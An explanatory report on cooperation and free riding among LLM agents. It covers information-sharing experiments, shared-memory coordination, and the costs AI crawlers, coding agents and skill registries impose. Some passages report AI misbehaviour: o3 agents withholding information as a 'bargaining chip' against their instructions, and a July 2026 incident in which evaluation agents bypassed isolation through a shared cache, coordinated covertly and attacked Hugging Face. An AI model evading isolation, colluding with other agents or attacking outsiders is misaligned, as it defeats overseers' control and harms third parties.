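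A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending information earns the sender nothing and costs it nothing, so a purely selfish agent would be indifferent about sending it. The researchers prompt every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate, so an agent that follows its instructions would always send. As a benchmark, the researchers use a simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately, which completes about 204 tasks.

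A group can fall short of 204 because agents don't send, or because they don't ask for the right pieces or don't submit finished work. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, no agent can fail by forgetting to ask, so a low score suggests that agents aren't sending. When software answers all the requests, no agent can withhold anything, so a low score suggests that agents are bad at asking or submitting. ("Unwilling" here just means that a model can send and doesn't.)

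| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Each figure is the share of benchmark tasks finished, averaged over five runs for the unassisted condition. OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness to share. Its agents finished almost all tasks when software sent them the information, but very few when they depended on one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared readily but asked for information badly.

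The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and the researchers searched these for phrases about withholding or leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading and the agent would have lost nothing by sending it.

The diagnosis of unwillingness is doubtful for o3-mini. Automating the requests removes one way to fail, so scores should rise or stay the same, but o3-mini's fell from 50% to 17%. When its agents made their own requests, they answered about 95% of those they received, and their notes almost never mentioned withholding. With automated requests, they also submitted only 61% of the tasks they could have finished, down from 95%, which is a failure to complete their own work. Perhaps the automated requests filled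 the prompts with so many messages that the agents lost track. GPT-5-mini's score also fell, from 39% to 19%, although its agents had answered fewer than half of the requests before automation.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem by paying the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, which nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. They call this a small incentive because it is 10% of a task's value. But a task can need up to four pieces from other agents, so the bonuses could total 40% of its value. The money also came from outside the game, and a real group would need a way to fund the bonuses.

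The researchers also tried adding three steps to the prompt, which told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit as soon as they can. Output rose by 83% for o3 and by 99% for GPT-5-mini, which gained more from these instructions than from the bonus. Since the instructions didn't change the payoffs, some of what looks like unwillingness may be agents failing to work out what "cooperate" means in practice. Hiding the other agents' earnings, public messages and the agents' own old notes all at once also helped most models, but Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%.

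The paper's title question, whether more capable models cooperate less, remains open. The correlation between general capability and output was close to zero (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The experiment does show that free sharing can fail even when agents have a common goal. Hogg's argument about limited information explains some such failures, but it doesn't explain these very well, because each agent could see from the directory and the incoming requests exactly what would help.

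### How incentives, language and visibility change contributions

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) extended FAIRGAME, a program for running games between language models, to test whether models contribute more when the multiplier is higher. Three agents played ten rounds, a number they knew in advance, and in each round every agent either contributed 10 or kept it. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, in English and Vietnamese.

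At a multiplier of 1.1, an agent that contributes 10 gets back 3.67 and loses 6.33. At 2.9, it gets back 9.67 and loses only 0.33, while the other two agents together gain 19.33. All three models contributed more often at higher multipliers. But contribution rates started at around 40% to 60% and fell over the ten rounds. By the end, the agents had mostly settled on keeping their money.

Contributions also fell faster and further in Vietnamese than in English, even though the payoffs were identical. When the researchers told agents to be selfish, contributions fell to between 0% and 2% for every model. When they told agents to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, and Mistral Large contributed about equally in both. The experiment is small, with six to ten runs behind each curve. The researchers suggest that the language effect comes from different cues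 about fairness in the training data, but this is a guess.

GPT-4o took part in both this experiment and the one with sanctions, where it never free-rode. The difference could be due to the design of Huynh and colleagues' experiment, which offered no sanctions, announced the last round and allowed only all-or-nothing contributions, so an agent inclined to give half could not. A model's cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules of the game.

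What agents can see of one another also matters. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) used the same numbers as the earlier ten-agent example, with 20 tokens per agent per round and a multiplier of 5. Ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, played for 20 rounds. By default, each agent could see its own history and the total in the pool. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past contributions, up to 90 links, when every agent could see the past contributions of all the others. They ran each condition 12 times.

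The group earned the most when agents could observe few others or none. Its total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 9,299 when no agents could observe each other and 5,514 when all could. These totals correspond to average contributions of roughly 13 and 6 tokens. Ilami and Heydari found that, in individual decisions, agents moved towards the choices of those they observed, so low contributions spread. Seeing a free rider apparently encouraged copying more than it shamed agents into giving. Agents had no way to punish free riders, so making them visible served no other purpose.

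Two other games from the same study are relevant to exposed capabilities. In one, an agent could take a safe 10 or spend 8 to try an unknown option that was always worth 24 to everybody. This resembles working out a route to a website, where the others can learn from one agent's attempt whether to try it themselves. More links raised the group's payoff from 1,823 to 2,031, close to the maximum of about 2,050. Copying helped because the unknown option was a good one. However, exploring also benefited the explorer, so the game lacks the conflict of interest that makes production difficult.

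The second game is closer to an endpoint with limited capacity. Each of ten agents chose between going to a bar and staying at home. The bar was worth 10 to each visitor if fewer than seven agents went and −2 otherwise, while staying at home was worth 1. When all the agents could see one another's past choices, the group's total payoff fell from 192 to 125, about what it would have been if everyone had always stayed at home. Telling agents which services their neighbours use may likewise lead them all to choose the same one.

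The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model, a small and old one. A larger model might respond to a visible free rider by contributing more, or by reasoning that the others will soon copy it. The contrast between the games is more likely to hold for other models than the size of any effect, because the contrast requires only that agents imitate one another.

### Using results that nobody meant to share

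The agents in all of these experiments knew that others were present. Exposure can also be accidental. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI evaluations were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they noticed traces of other agents in a shared software cache and began using it as a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

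Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) cite this incident as the reason for the controlled version they ran in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store for named values. The prompt described the store as part of each agent's own workspace, useful for saving intermediate results, and never mentioned other agents.

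Two of the four agents needed each other's results. In one trial, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838 and another the digits of 861298, and the correct answer for both was the product of the two sums, 39 × 34 = 1,326. Each agent knew only its own number, so it could get the other sum only by finding a result its partner had saved. The other two agents could solve their problems alone.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including several released in 2026, generally with 50 trials per condition. A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the software from a written description without seeing the original code or results. Both sides used digital fingerprints to fix their designs and data before exchanging results, but much of the original lab's main data came after its author had seen some early results from the rebuilt version. In November 2026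 they ran an extension, with its design fixed in advance, to find out what caused the coordination. The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are below, with the original software first in each pair.

| Condition | Trials in which an agent read another's entry | Trials in which both partners got the answer | Trials in which a partner saved a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store, told to check again | 50 and 50 of 50 | 49 and 47 | 50 and 50 |
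| Shared store, not told to check again | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 28 and 23 |
| Private stores, told to check again | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |

When each agent had a private store, there were no joint successes, even though the prompts and commands were the same and the agents kept saving values. In a separate control with no store at all, GPT-5-nano's joint successes fell from 15 of 49 trials to none in the original software, and from 8 of 50 to none in the rebuilt version. Both results were expected, because without a shared store an agent could only have guessed its partner's half, but they rule out a hidden route through another part of the software.

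Agents that needed a partner's value read it only when their instructions told them to "check your workspace again before submitting", a clause in an ordinary sentence about persistence. With or without the clause, every such agent looked in the store at its first step, when it was still empty, and the partner typically saved the value one step later. With the clause, 99 of 100 agents in the original software and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one looked again after that, and all of them read the value. Without it, none did. Some had already submitted an answer, and others kept working but never looked again.

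Removing the clause also made GPT-6 Astra save fewer values, as the last column of the table shows. In the original software, GPT-5.4-mini saved values about as often with the clause as without it, but it read another agent's entry in 33 of 50 trials with the clause, compared with 11 without it. In the rebuilt version, the clause had no visible effect on GPT-5.4-mini, though many of those trials failed for technical reasons.

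Models differed most in whether they saved anything. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a needed value in every valid trial of the main study. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 trials in the original software, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in none of 100. When a listing showed an agent somebody else's entry, an agent almost always read one (493 of 501 trials). When the researchers put the partners' values in the store beforehand, all four models tested, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, got the joint answer in at least 96% of valid trials.

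These models produced too few shared results, and selfishness had little to do with it. An agent that didn't know about the others couldn't have been free-riding on them or being generous to them. It saved values only when that served its own purposes, and its partner benefited by accident. An easy way to get more shared results may be to instruct agents to save their intermediate work and to look for other agents' work later than they otherwise would.

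Agents that share a store can also overwrite one another's data. In the trial with the digit sums, the two agents that worked alone both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", and the later value replaced the earlier one. The agent that had saved the earlier value read the wrong number, recognised the error and submitted its own answer. Names in a shared store are rival, like space in a prompt, because two agents can't keep different values under the same name. When the second researcher wrote new prompts, GPT-5-nano read another agent's value in 17 of 50 trials, but mostly because agents had chosen the same name, such as "calc", and overwritten one another. None of those trials ended in a joint success. Counting how often agents read one another's data would therefore have overstated how much they cooperated.

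In the rebuilt software, Abrahamsson and colleagues also found that an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini read another agent's entry in 22 of 30 valid trials with reasoning effort set to none, and in 7 of 28 with effort set to low. The agents saved fewer values at the low setting. The researchers treat the difference as an association because technical failures had removed different trials from the two sets. GPT-6 Astra showed no such difference between its two lowest settings. These results are at most a reason to repeat the public goods experiment on current models.

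### What the experiments leave out

In a token game, the prompt states the payoffs, but an agent that has just worked out a website's interface would have to estimate how many others need the result, what it is worth to them and whether they would find it. A model's behavior in the game may not predict whether it shares its work. A model that contributes generously when it can see the multiplier may never think of publishing a skill. Another may free-ride in the game and still publish because its instructions include a step for saving work.

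Public goods games are also well known, and the training data presumably includes papers and textbooks about them. When o1-mini explains that contributing nothing is its best move, it could be working this out or repeating what it was trained on. Huynh and colleagues observed that contributions start at around half and then decline, which resembles the usual result with human subjects. Models could produce this pattern by responding to the payoffs or by imitating descriptions of people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the story, but this helps only a little because a capable model can recognise the game from its formula.

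Small changes in wording and software can affect results as much as a change of model. When the second researcher used the original prompts, GPT-6 Astra had 50 joint successes in 50 trials, but with the researcher's own prompts it had 13. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost all 50 trials under the new prompts because it often wrote a sentence before its command, and the new program rejected such replies. It lost none with the original prompts and a more tolerant program. Someone who ran only the strict version might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. Most of the experiments with games used a single piece of software, so it is unclear how far their results would hold if the software were rebuilt. Ilami and Heydari also told agents in their prompt that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, which may well have raised the amounts the agents gave.

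Another gap is that the groups consisted of copies of one model, whereas an open registry would bring together different models with different owners. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite work by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Results from a group of ten cooperative agents also don't show what happens when one persistent free rider joins.

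The most serious gap is in how much work agents must do to produce what they share. Agents in the public goods games give up tokens, which are numbers in a prompt, and contributing more takes no more work than contributing less. Agents in Yadav and colleagues' company share information they already have. Saving a value in the shared store uses one of an agent's 20 steps. In none of these cases does an agent have to spend a large part of its budget building and testing something that others can then load without doing that work. An experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler, described by Abrahamsson and colleagues, comes closer because agents in a simulated world build devices that later agents can copy and improve. But the shared world is a deliberate part of that task.

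In a more direct test, each agent would have its own computing budget and a stream of real tasks. It could either solve each task with as little compute as possible or use extra compute to write a skill for a shared registry. Researchers could then vary how many agents benefit, whether an agent receives anything when others reuse its skills, and whether all the agents belong to one owner. They would also need a condition in which each agent can reuse only its own skills, to distinguish agents that write skills for the group from those that expect to need the skills again themselves.

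## Where do the costs fall in practice?

In the experiments, an agent that shared something gave up tokens or one of its 20 steps. Outside the laboratory, people lose bandwidth, working hours and income, and they often aren't the people whose agents benefit. The evidence covers four kinds of case and is much better for some than for others.

| Case | Producer | User | Main cost, and who bears it | Evidence |
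|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open websites | Volunteers, and the organisations that host their work | Training crawlers and live agents | Serving cost, borne by the host | Hosts' own figures for bots; hearsay for live agents |
| Open-source software | Maintainers | Programmers and their agents | Lost income and review time, borne by maintainers | An economic model, one company's account and a study of 294 projects |
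| Paid language models | The model's developer | A rival that trains on the outputs | Exposure cost, borne by the developer | Contract terms and allegations |
| Skill registries | Skill authors | Agents that load the skills | Theft and checking, borne by users | Large studies of public skills |

### Serving crawlers and live agents

Two kinds of program read websites for AI systems. A training crawler copies pages in bulk for training models. A live agent fetches pages to carry out a user's immediate request. Nearly all published figures on the load on websites concern crawlers, or bots in general.

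Some of the most detailed figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Volunteers write the articles and upload the files, and the Foundation pays for the servers. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand has grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025), citing the same announcement, adds that bandwidth for multimedia downloads grew by 50% and that the Foundation had trouble serving human readers during traffic spikes.

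Bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only 35% of its pageviews. In a set of slides, Wikimedia explains the gap by how its caches work. A cache holds copies of pages that people have recently asked for, and human requests often go no further. Crawlers visit every address, including pages that hardly anyone reads, so more of their requests travel on to the main data centre. Per pageview, bots generate about 3.4 times as much of the expensive traffic as humans do. (This is only a rough comparison, since the expensive traffic also includes requests that aren't pageviews.)

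A host's serving cost therefore depends on which pages it serves as well as how many. Another reader of a popular article costs Wikimedia almost nothing, while a crawler that requests a million obscure articles makes the data centre do work for each one. During a spike, users compete for the capacity to deliver an article, even though its text remains non-rival.

The 65% figure is for bots in general, and search engines and archives run crawlers too, so not all of it can be attributed to AI training. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* notes that the Foundation doesn't say who operates the bots. AI developers probably caused the growth, given its timing and the demand for images.

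Other hosts report similar trouble. Linux Weekly News said automated requests had slowed its site for everyone, according to heise online. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source projects struggling with aggressive crawlers and notes that it isn't practical for these projects to sue the operators, as some companies have done. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found disruption at many online cultural collections, but not all. Most collections don't notice bots until something goes wrong. Because bots tend to arrive in bursts, a yearly average could look harmless for a site that had spent several days offline.

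Hosts may also be losing readers. FlowingData (2025) quotes Wikimedia's estimate that human pageviews fell by roughly 8% compared with the same months in 2024, which the Foundation attributes to generative AI and social media. The estimate followed an update to its bot detection, so part of the fall could come from stricter bot counting, unless the Foundation recounted 2024 in the same way. If the decline is real, it affects how content is produced as well as how it is served, because Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers. The commentary *Mining the commons* argues that donors have been unwittingly subsidising the training of proprietary models. That fairly describes who paid for the bandwidth, but nobody has published what share of the Foundation's bill this subsidy makes up.

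Live agents are harder to assess. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) say platforms have told them that an agent answering one user's query may cause 20 times as much traffic as a human would. If that were typical, a site where 5% of users switched to agents would see its total traffic nearly double. But these platforms have reasons to block agents, and the paper gives no measurements. The paper also says that training crawlers still cause most of the automated load.

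A developer can crawl a page once and use it in a model that answers millions of questions, so the load on the host doesn't rise with each answer. A live agent goes back to the site for every task, so its load grows with use. But some of its visits replace visits the user would have made, and it may ask for the same popular pages that people do, which take little work to serve from a cache. Finding out which effect is larger would require separate counts of the two kinds of traffic.

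### Open-source software when agents do the reading

The maintainer of an open-source package can lose income without any visible increase in load, unlike a web host, which sees the requests it pays for.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how this could happen. In vibe coding, an AI agent builds software by choosing and combining existing packages, with little or no programming by hand. The person using the agent may never learn which packages it chose.

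In the model, a developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be. Once its quality is clear, the developer decides whether to publish it. Publishing has a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and upkeep, and earns a reward for each user. The reward represents reputation, job offers, consulting work and sales of paid extras. Better packages attract more users, so only those above some level of quality are worth publishing.

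AI makes existing packages easier to use, which lowers developers' costs because they build new software out of old. In the model, this saving is about 12% when 70% of use goes through AI. But people who work through an agent don't read the documentation, visit the project's website or come across the paid version. Koren and colleagues assume that these users bring the maintainer nothing, so at the same level of AI use, the average reward per user falls by 70%.

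A 12% saving can't make up for a 70% loss. Fewer developers start projects and fewer projects get published, which makes the next round of software more expensive to build and discourages still more developers. The second column below is a variant where developers use AI to build software but everyone still deals with the packages directly. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, using its preferred values and an AI share of 70%.

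| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users also go through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | none | −70% |
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Projects published | none | −70% |
| Average quality of published projects | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The result depends on the assumption about maintainers' income. If AI users brought in as much as direct users, only the cost saving would remain, and more projects would start. The paper calculates that maintainers could lose about 11% of the reward per user before the number of new projects fell below its old level. Losses would stay within that limit only if each AI user brought in at least 84% of what a direct user does, or if 84% of maintainers' income came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software.

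The assumption is extreme for open source as a whole. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' working time. An employer that pays someone to maintain a package because its own products rely on it won't stop when fewer people read the documentation. The model also leaves out programmers who write a tool for personal use and publish it because that takes little extra effort. Like the heavy users in the earlier examples, they don't need any reward from others.

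The assumption fits some projects much better. Tailwind CSS is a popular toolkit for styling web pages, and its maker sells related products. Koren and colleagues quote Tailwind's creator as saying that visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people use Tailwind than ever. This is one company's account, and revenue can fall for other reasons, but the pattern matches the model's prediction.

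Better causal evidence exists for a related kind of public good. Noroozian and colleagues describe a study of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had dropped by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't readily available. Later readers and later models can't use answers that were never posted. Some of the missing questions had probably been answered many times already, so the loss of useful knowledge may be smaller than 25%.

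The direction of the effect in the model deserves more confidence than its size. The size depends a good deal on how easily users switch between packages, for example, and nobody has measured this for open-source software, so Koren and colleagues used an estimate from video games. The paper is probably most useful as a reason to ask, about any exposed capability, whether its producer earns anything when the user is an agent instead of a person.

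### When checking costs more than producing

Agents also contribute to open-source projects, and maintainers have to review what they send. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that AI-assisted contributors overuse reviewers' time. "Slop" is output that looks competent, takes little effort to make and comes in large quantities. Many people can use the same code without depleting it, but an hour spent reviewing one contribution isn't available for another. The contributor gets credit for the submission and leaves the reviewer to check it.

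The burden on maintainers can change as AI tools improve, as happened with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. The maintainers ended the payments in January 2026. By October, according to Baltes and colleagues, the maintainer Daniel Stenberg said that invented reports had largely disappeared. Accurate reports written with AI still came in large numbers, however, and were often hundreds of lines long. These reports help everyone who relies on curl, but they still take the maintainers time to handle.

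Linux has had trouble with duplicate bug reports because different people ran the same AI tools on its code. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, called the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". A bug report is a best-shot good, because one good report of a bug is enough. In the volunteer's dilemma, the wasted effort falls on the agents that make surplus copies. Here, most of it falls on the reviewer, who has to read a report to find out that it is a duplicate. The sender therefore has even less reason to check whether somebody else has already reported the bug.

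Afroz and colleagues looked for signs of overload in 294 widely used projects with about 1.2 million pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer reviews before merging. They fitted a statistical model to weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 and compared its projections for 2025 with the actual figures. Contributors submitted 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 more a week. The share that maintainers merged was 1.1% below the projection overall. Among people who contributed to a project only once, it was 18.2% below, a fall from roughly half to roughly two-fifths.

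The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than these figures support. Only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week came from one-time contributors. Nearly all the rest came from repeat contributors, and maintainers still merged most of what those contributors sent. One project, Kibana, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the total excess. Much of the extra load may therefore come from regular contributors getting more done, which takes up reviewers' time but also benefits the projects.

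The study can't establish that AI caused the changes, either. It treats the whole of 2025 as the moment when AI arrived, has no comparison group and relies on timing instead of identifying which pull requests involved AI. Maintainers may also have become quicker to reject strangers because they suspected AI. The measures for pull requests passed a placebo test, which checks whether the method finds an effect at a date when there shouldn't be one, but the measures for issues (bug reports and requests) failed. The number of issues in 2025 was also 8% lower than projected, although the researchers had expected it to be higher.

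Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers about their responses and asked 229 people in open source which of these they would be likely to adopt. Stricter automated tests were the most popular, at 73%, and 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Only 34% were likely to spread the work of sorting submissions across more people. The popular responses save reviewers' time, but they also turn away beginners who are trying to learn, and projects find their future maintainers among those beginners. One mentor wrote that this was the first year in their group's ten-year history that it had blocked contributors.

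### Copying a model through its paid interface

Hosting a capability normally lets its developer control who benefits from it, but language models are a partial exception. A rival that collects enough of a model's answers can train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The rival then gets part of the benefit of the developer's training without paying for it, and the developer may lose customers to the rival's model.

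Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. The ban shows that OpenAI considers distillation a threat, but it isn't evidence that any particular rival has done it. Developers have publicly accused rivals of distillation, but these accusations should be treated as allegations because outsiders can seldom check either side's account. The accuser holds the records of who asked its model what, and the accused holds the training data. A resemblance between two models doesn't prove distillation, because the public web contains a lot of model-written text and an ordinary crawler will pick some of it up.

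Distillation also differs from most free riding in that the rival pays something. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model, and a rival buys $1 million worth of answers at a price that just covers the computation. The rival has paid the whole serving cost but none of the production cost. The developer loses little if the rival sells its copy in a market the developer doesn't serve, but if the rival undercuts the developer's main product, the developer may no longer be able to recover the cost of training its next model. How often rivals undercut developers this way is unknown, and a rival still needs computing power and skilled staff to make use of the answers.

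Model developers also train on other people's work. Tan and colleagues point out that Wikipedia and its sister projects have long been central to the training data for language models. Wikimedia's licence permits reuse and OpenAI's contract forbids it, but the economic position is similar because in each case someone trains a model on work that others paid to produce. Tan and colleagues also argue that programmers who use commercial coding agents hand over valuable data in their prompts, corrections and feedback, some of which would once have gone into public forums.

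Attempts to prevent copying have costs of their own. Tan and colleagues warn that restrictive terms can get in the way of independent evaluation and red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A developer that wants to stop rivals may then also stop the people who check whether its model is safe. (Tan and colleagues are arguing for publicly funded AI, so they have reason to stress the disadvantages of private control.)

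### Malicious and neglected skills

In a skill registry, users bear much of the exposure cost. The ClawHavoc campaign mentioned earlier put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a single marketplace, according to Jiang and colleagues. The skills stole passwords saved in browsers, the contents of cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programs use to access paid services.

Even a low rate of malicious skills adds up for an agent that loads many of them. At the rate of 0.4% cited earlier, an agent that picked 20 skills at random would have about an 8% chance of loading at least one malicious skill. Agents don't pick at random, though. Using only skills from well-known authors should lower the risk, while an attacker who imitates a popular skill could raise it.

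Skills are more often neglected than malicious. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 84,200 skills on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, between September 2025 and April 2026. After publication, 58.5% of the skills received fewer than five changes, and only 4% received more than 20. The study excluded skills with three or fewer recorded versions, so the share of all public skills that get little upkeep is probably higher. Few changes don't prove neglect, since a skill for formatting dates may need none, but a skill tied to a particular website may stop working after the next redesign. Most of the frequently changed skills were packages with extra scripts or documents, often tied to a specific project.

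Skill authors also leave much of the checking to users. Only 35.2% of the skills include steps for verifying the result, so an agent using one of the rest has to work out for itself whether the skill worked. About half explain what to do when something fails.

Attempts to make skills safer are hard to evaluate. Huang and colleagues ran two commercial scanners on skills before and after 876 changes that skill authors had apparently made for security reasons. The number of serious warnings fell in 15% of cases on one scanner and 11% on the other, rose in 12.5% and 7%, and otherwise stayed the same. Many of these changes may have done nothing useful, but scanners may miss real improvements, and a skill that started with no serious warnings couldn't improve on this measure. Either way, a security-fix label isn't a reason for a user to skip the check.

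Checking is also wasteful because each user repeats it. Suppose a skill costs $8 to write and $1 to check properly, and a thousand agents with different owners want to use it. If each owner pays for a separate check, together they spend $1,000 checking an $8 skill. One check would be enough if everybody could trust it, so a reliable check is a public good, and each owner would prefer that somebody else pay for it. An owner might reasonably skip a check that costs more than the skill saves, or decide not to use shared skills at all. Avoiding shared skills also hurts honest authors, because users can't tell their work from an attacker's.

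### Harm to people outside the group

Samuelson's condition compares a good's cost with its benefits to the agents that use it. If the good also lets them harm somebody else, that harm, h, belongs on the cost side:

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N > c + h

Agents that share only with one another have no reason to include h. Payments among them wouldn't help, because the person they harm isn't part of the arrangement.

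The clearest known example of costs falling on an outsider is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in the OpenAI evaluation whose agents attacked it. The agents' sharing worked as a skill registry is supposed to, with a few producers supplying a large group. According to *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026), about a dozen agents made the important discoveries, on the order of a hundred repeated and packaged them, and roughly 700 used the results. Hugging Face bore the harm, and the agents did not benefit, since OpenAI reported that the attack had not improved their scores.

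Most of the agents on the message board joined within a day. Graber argues that agents differed in how strongly they believed that the evaluation would check how they had reached their answers, and that the stronger this belief, the more an agent expected to gain by attacking. A series of discoveries, visible to all of them, then lowered the strength of belief needed to make attacking seem worthwhile, so many agents reached that conclusion at about the same time. Graber disputes the explanation that this was like a bank run, where each withdrawal makes the next customer more eager to withdraw. In the paper's basic model, agents have the usual incentive to free ride. Each additional attacker makes the group more likely to find something soon that every agent can use, so the others have more reason to wait.

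The argument rests on one incident, and the model takes the discoveries as given. Graber also acknowledges that some agents assigned work to others, and that the published records don't show whether the agents given work were more likely to attack. If the account is right, a smaller group would contain fewer potential attackers, but each would be just as likely to join once a discovery became public. Limiting what a few agents can pass on to all the others would then protect outsiders more than limiting the group's size.

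## How can the cost be divided among the users?

A group needs a rule for dividing the cost if it doesn't want the agent that did the work to bear all of it. If everyone knows what each agent needs, the main questions are which split is fair and whether any agent would do better by leaving the group. If each agent alone knows what the work is worth to it, the group has to ask, and the agents may have reason to lie.

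Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have different owners and use the same shopping site. A only looks up prices, which requires a tool that costs $3 to write. B also compares delivery times, and a tool that does both costs $9. C does both and places orders, which requires an $18 tool. The $18 tool does everything A and B need, so the group only has to write that one and split the $18.

### Splitting the bill when everyone's needs are known

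An equal split comes to $6 each. A will refuse, because it could write its own tool for $3. The split fails the *stand-alone test*, which requires that no agent or group pay more than it would to provide the good for itself. B alone passes the test, since its own tool would cost $9. A and B as a group do not, because they would pay $12 together but could write B's tool and share it for $9.

The group could instead charge in proportion to what each agent would pay alone. Those costs add up to $30 and the bill is $18, so each agent pays 60% of its stand-alone cost: $1.80 for A, $5.40 for B and $10.80 for C. This passes the test with these numbers, but it can fail with others. If another agent with B's needs joins, the rate falls to about 46%, and the three agents that don't place orders pay a total of about $9.69 for a tool they could write for $9. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson,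 2014) describes a method that fixes this. Charges rise in proportion until some group reaches its limit, then that group pays no more and the others cover the rest. In this example, the three agents would pay a total of $9 and C would pay the remaining $9.

The best-known rule splits each part of the tool equally among the agents that need that part.

| Part of the tool | Cost | Agents that need it | Each of them pays |
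|---|---|---|---|
| Price lookup | $3 | A, B, C | $1 |
| Delivery times | $6 | B, C | $3 |
| Placing orders | $9 | C | $9 |

A therefore pays $1, B pays $4 and C pays $13. Economists call this kind of problem an *airport game*, because a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves all the smaller ones. According to Thomson, people often come up with this rule themselves when they first see the problem, and it is standard for sharing the upkeep of irrigation ditches.

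The *Shapley value* gives the same charges by a different method. Suppose the agents join one at a time, and each pays whatever it adds to the bill. If they join in the order A, B, C, they pay $3, $6 and $9. If C joins first, it pays $18 and the others pay nothing. An agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all six possible orders. A pays $3 in the two orders where it comes first and nothing in the other four, so its average is $1. B pays $9 in the two orders where it comes first, $6 when only A is ahead of it, and nothing when C is ahead of it, so its average is $4. C's average is the remaining $13. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) shows that the two methods always agree when a group costs as much as its most demanding member.

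A free registry effectively uses a single order of arrival. The first agent to need a tool writes it, and later agents pay only for what is missing. Averaging over the possible orders keeps C from paying $5 more just because it arrived first.

*Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- *Balance*: the payments add up to the cost of serving everyone.
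- *Symmetry*: two agents that would add the same cost to any group pay the same.
- *Zero element*: an agent that adds no cost to any group pays nothing.
- *Additivity*: if a bill consists of two smaller bills, an agent's charge for the whole is the sum of its charges for the two.

These axioms are enough to derive the split if the three parts of the tool are treated as separate bills. A and B add nothing to the bill for placing orders, so they pay none of it, and by balance C pays the full $9. A adds nothing to the bill for delivery times, so B and C, which are in the same position, pay $3 each. All three are in the same position on price lookup, so they split that bill equally. By additivity, each agent's total is the sum of its shares. The same argument works even if no agent's needs include another's. If A needs a French version and B a German one, each pays for its own translation and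 they split the cost of whatever they have in common.

Additivity is the axiom most open to dispute, because it is more about convenient bookkeeping than fairness. Thomson describes several rules based on other ideas of equality. One makes payments as equal as the stand-alone test allows. Another makes the savings from joining as equal as possible without paying anyone to join.

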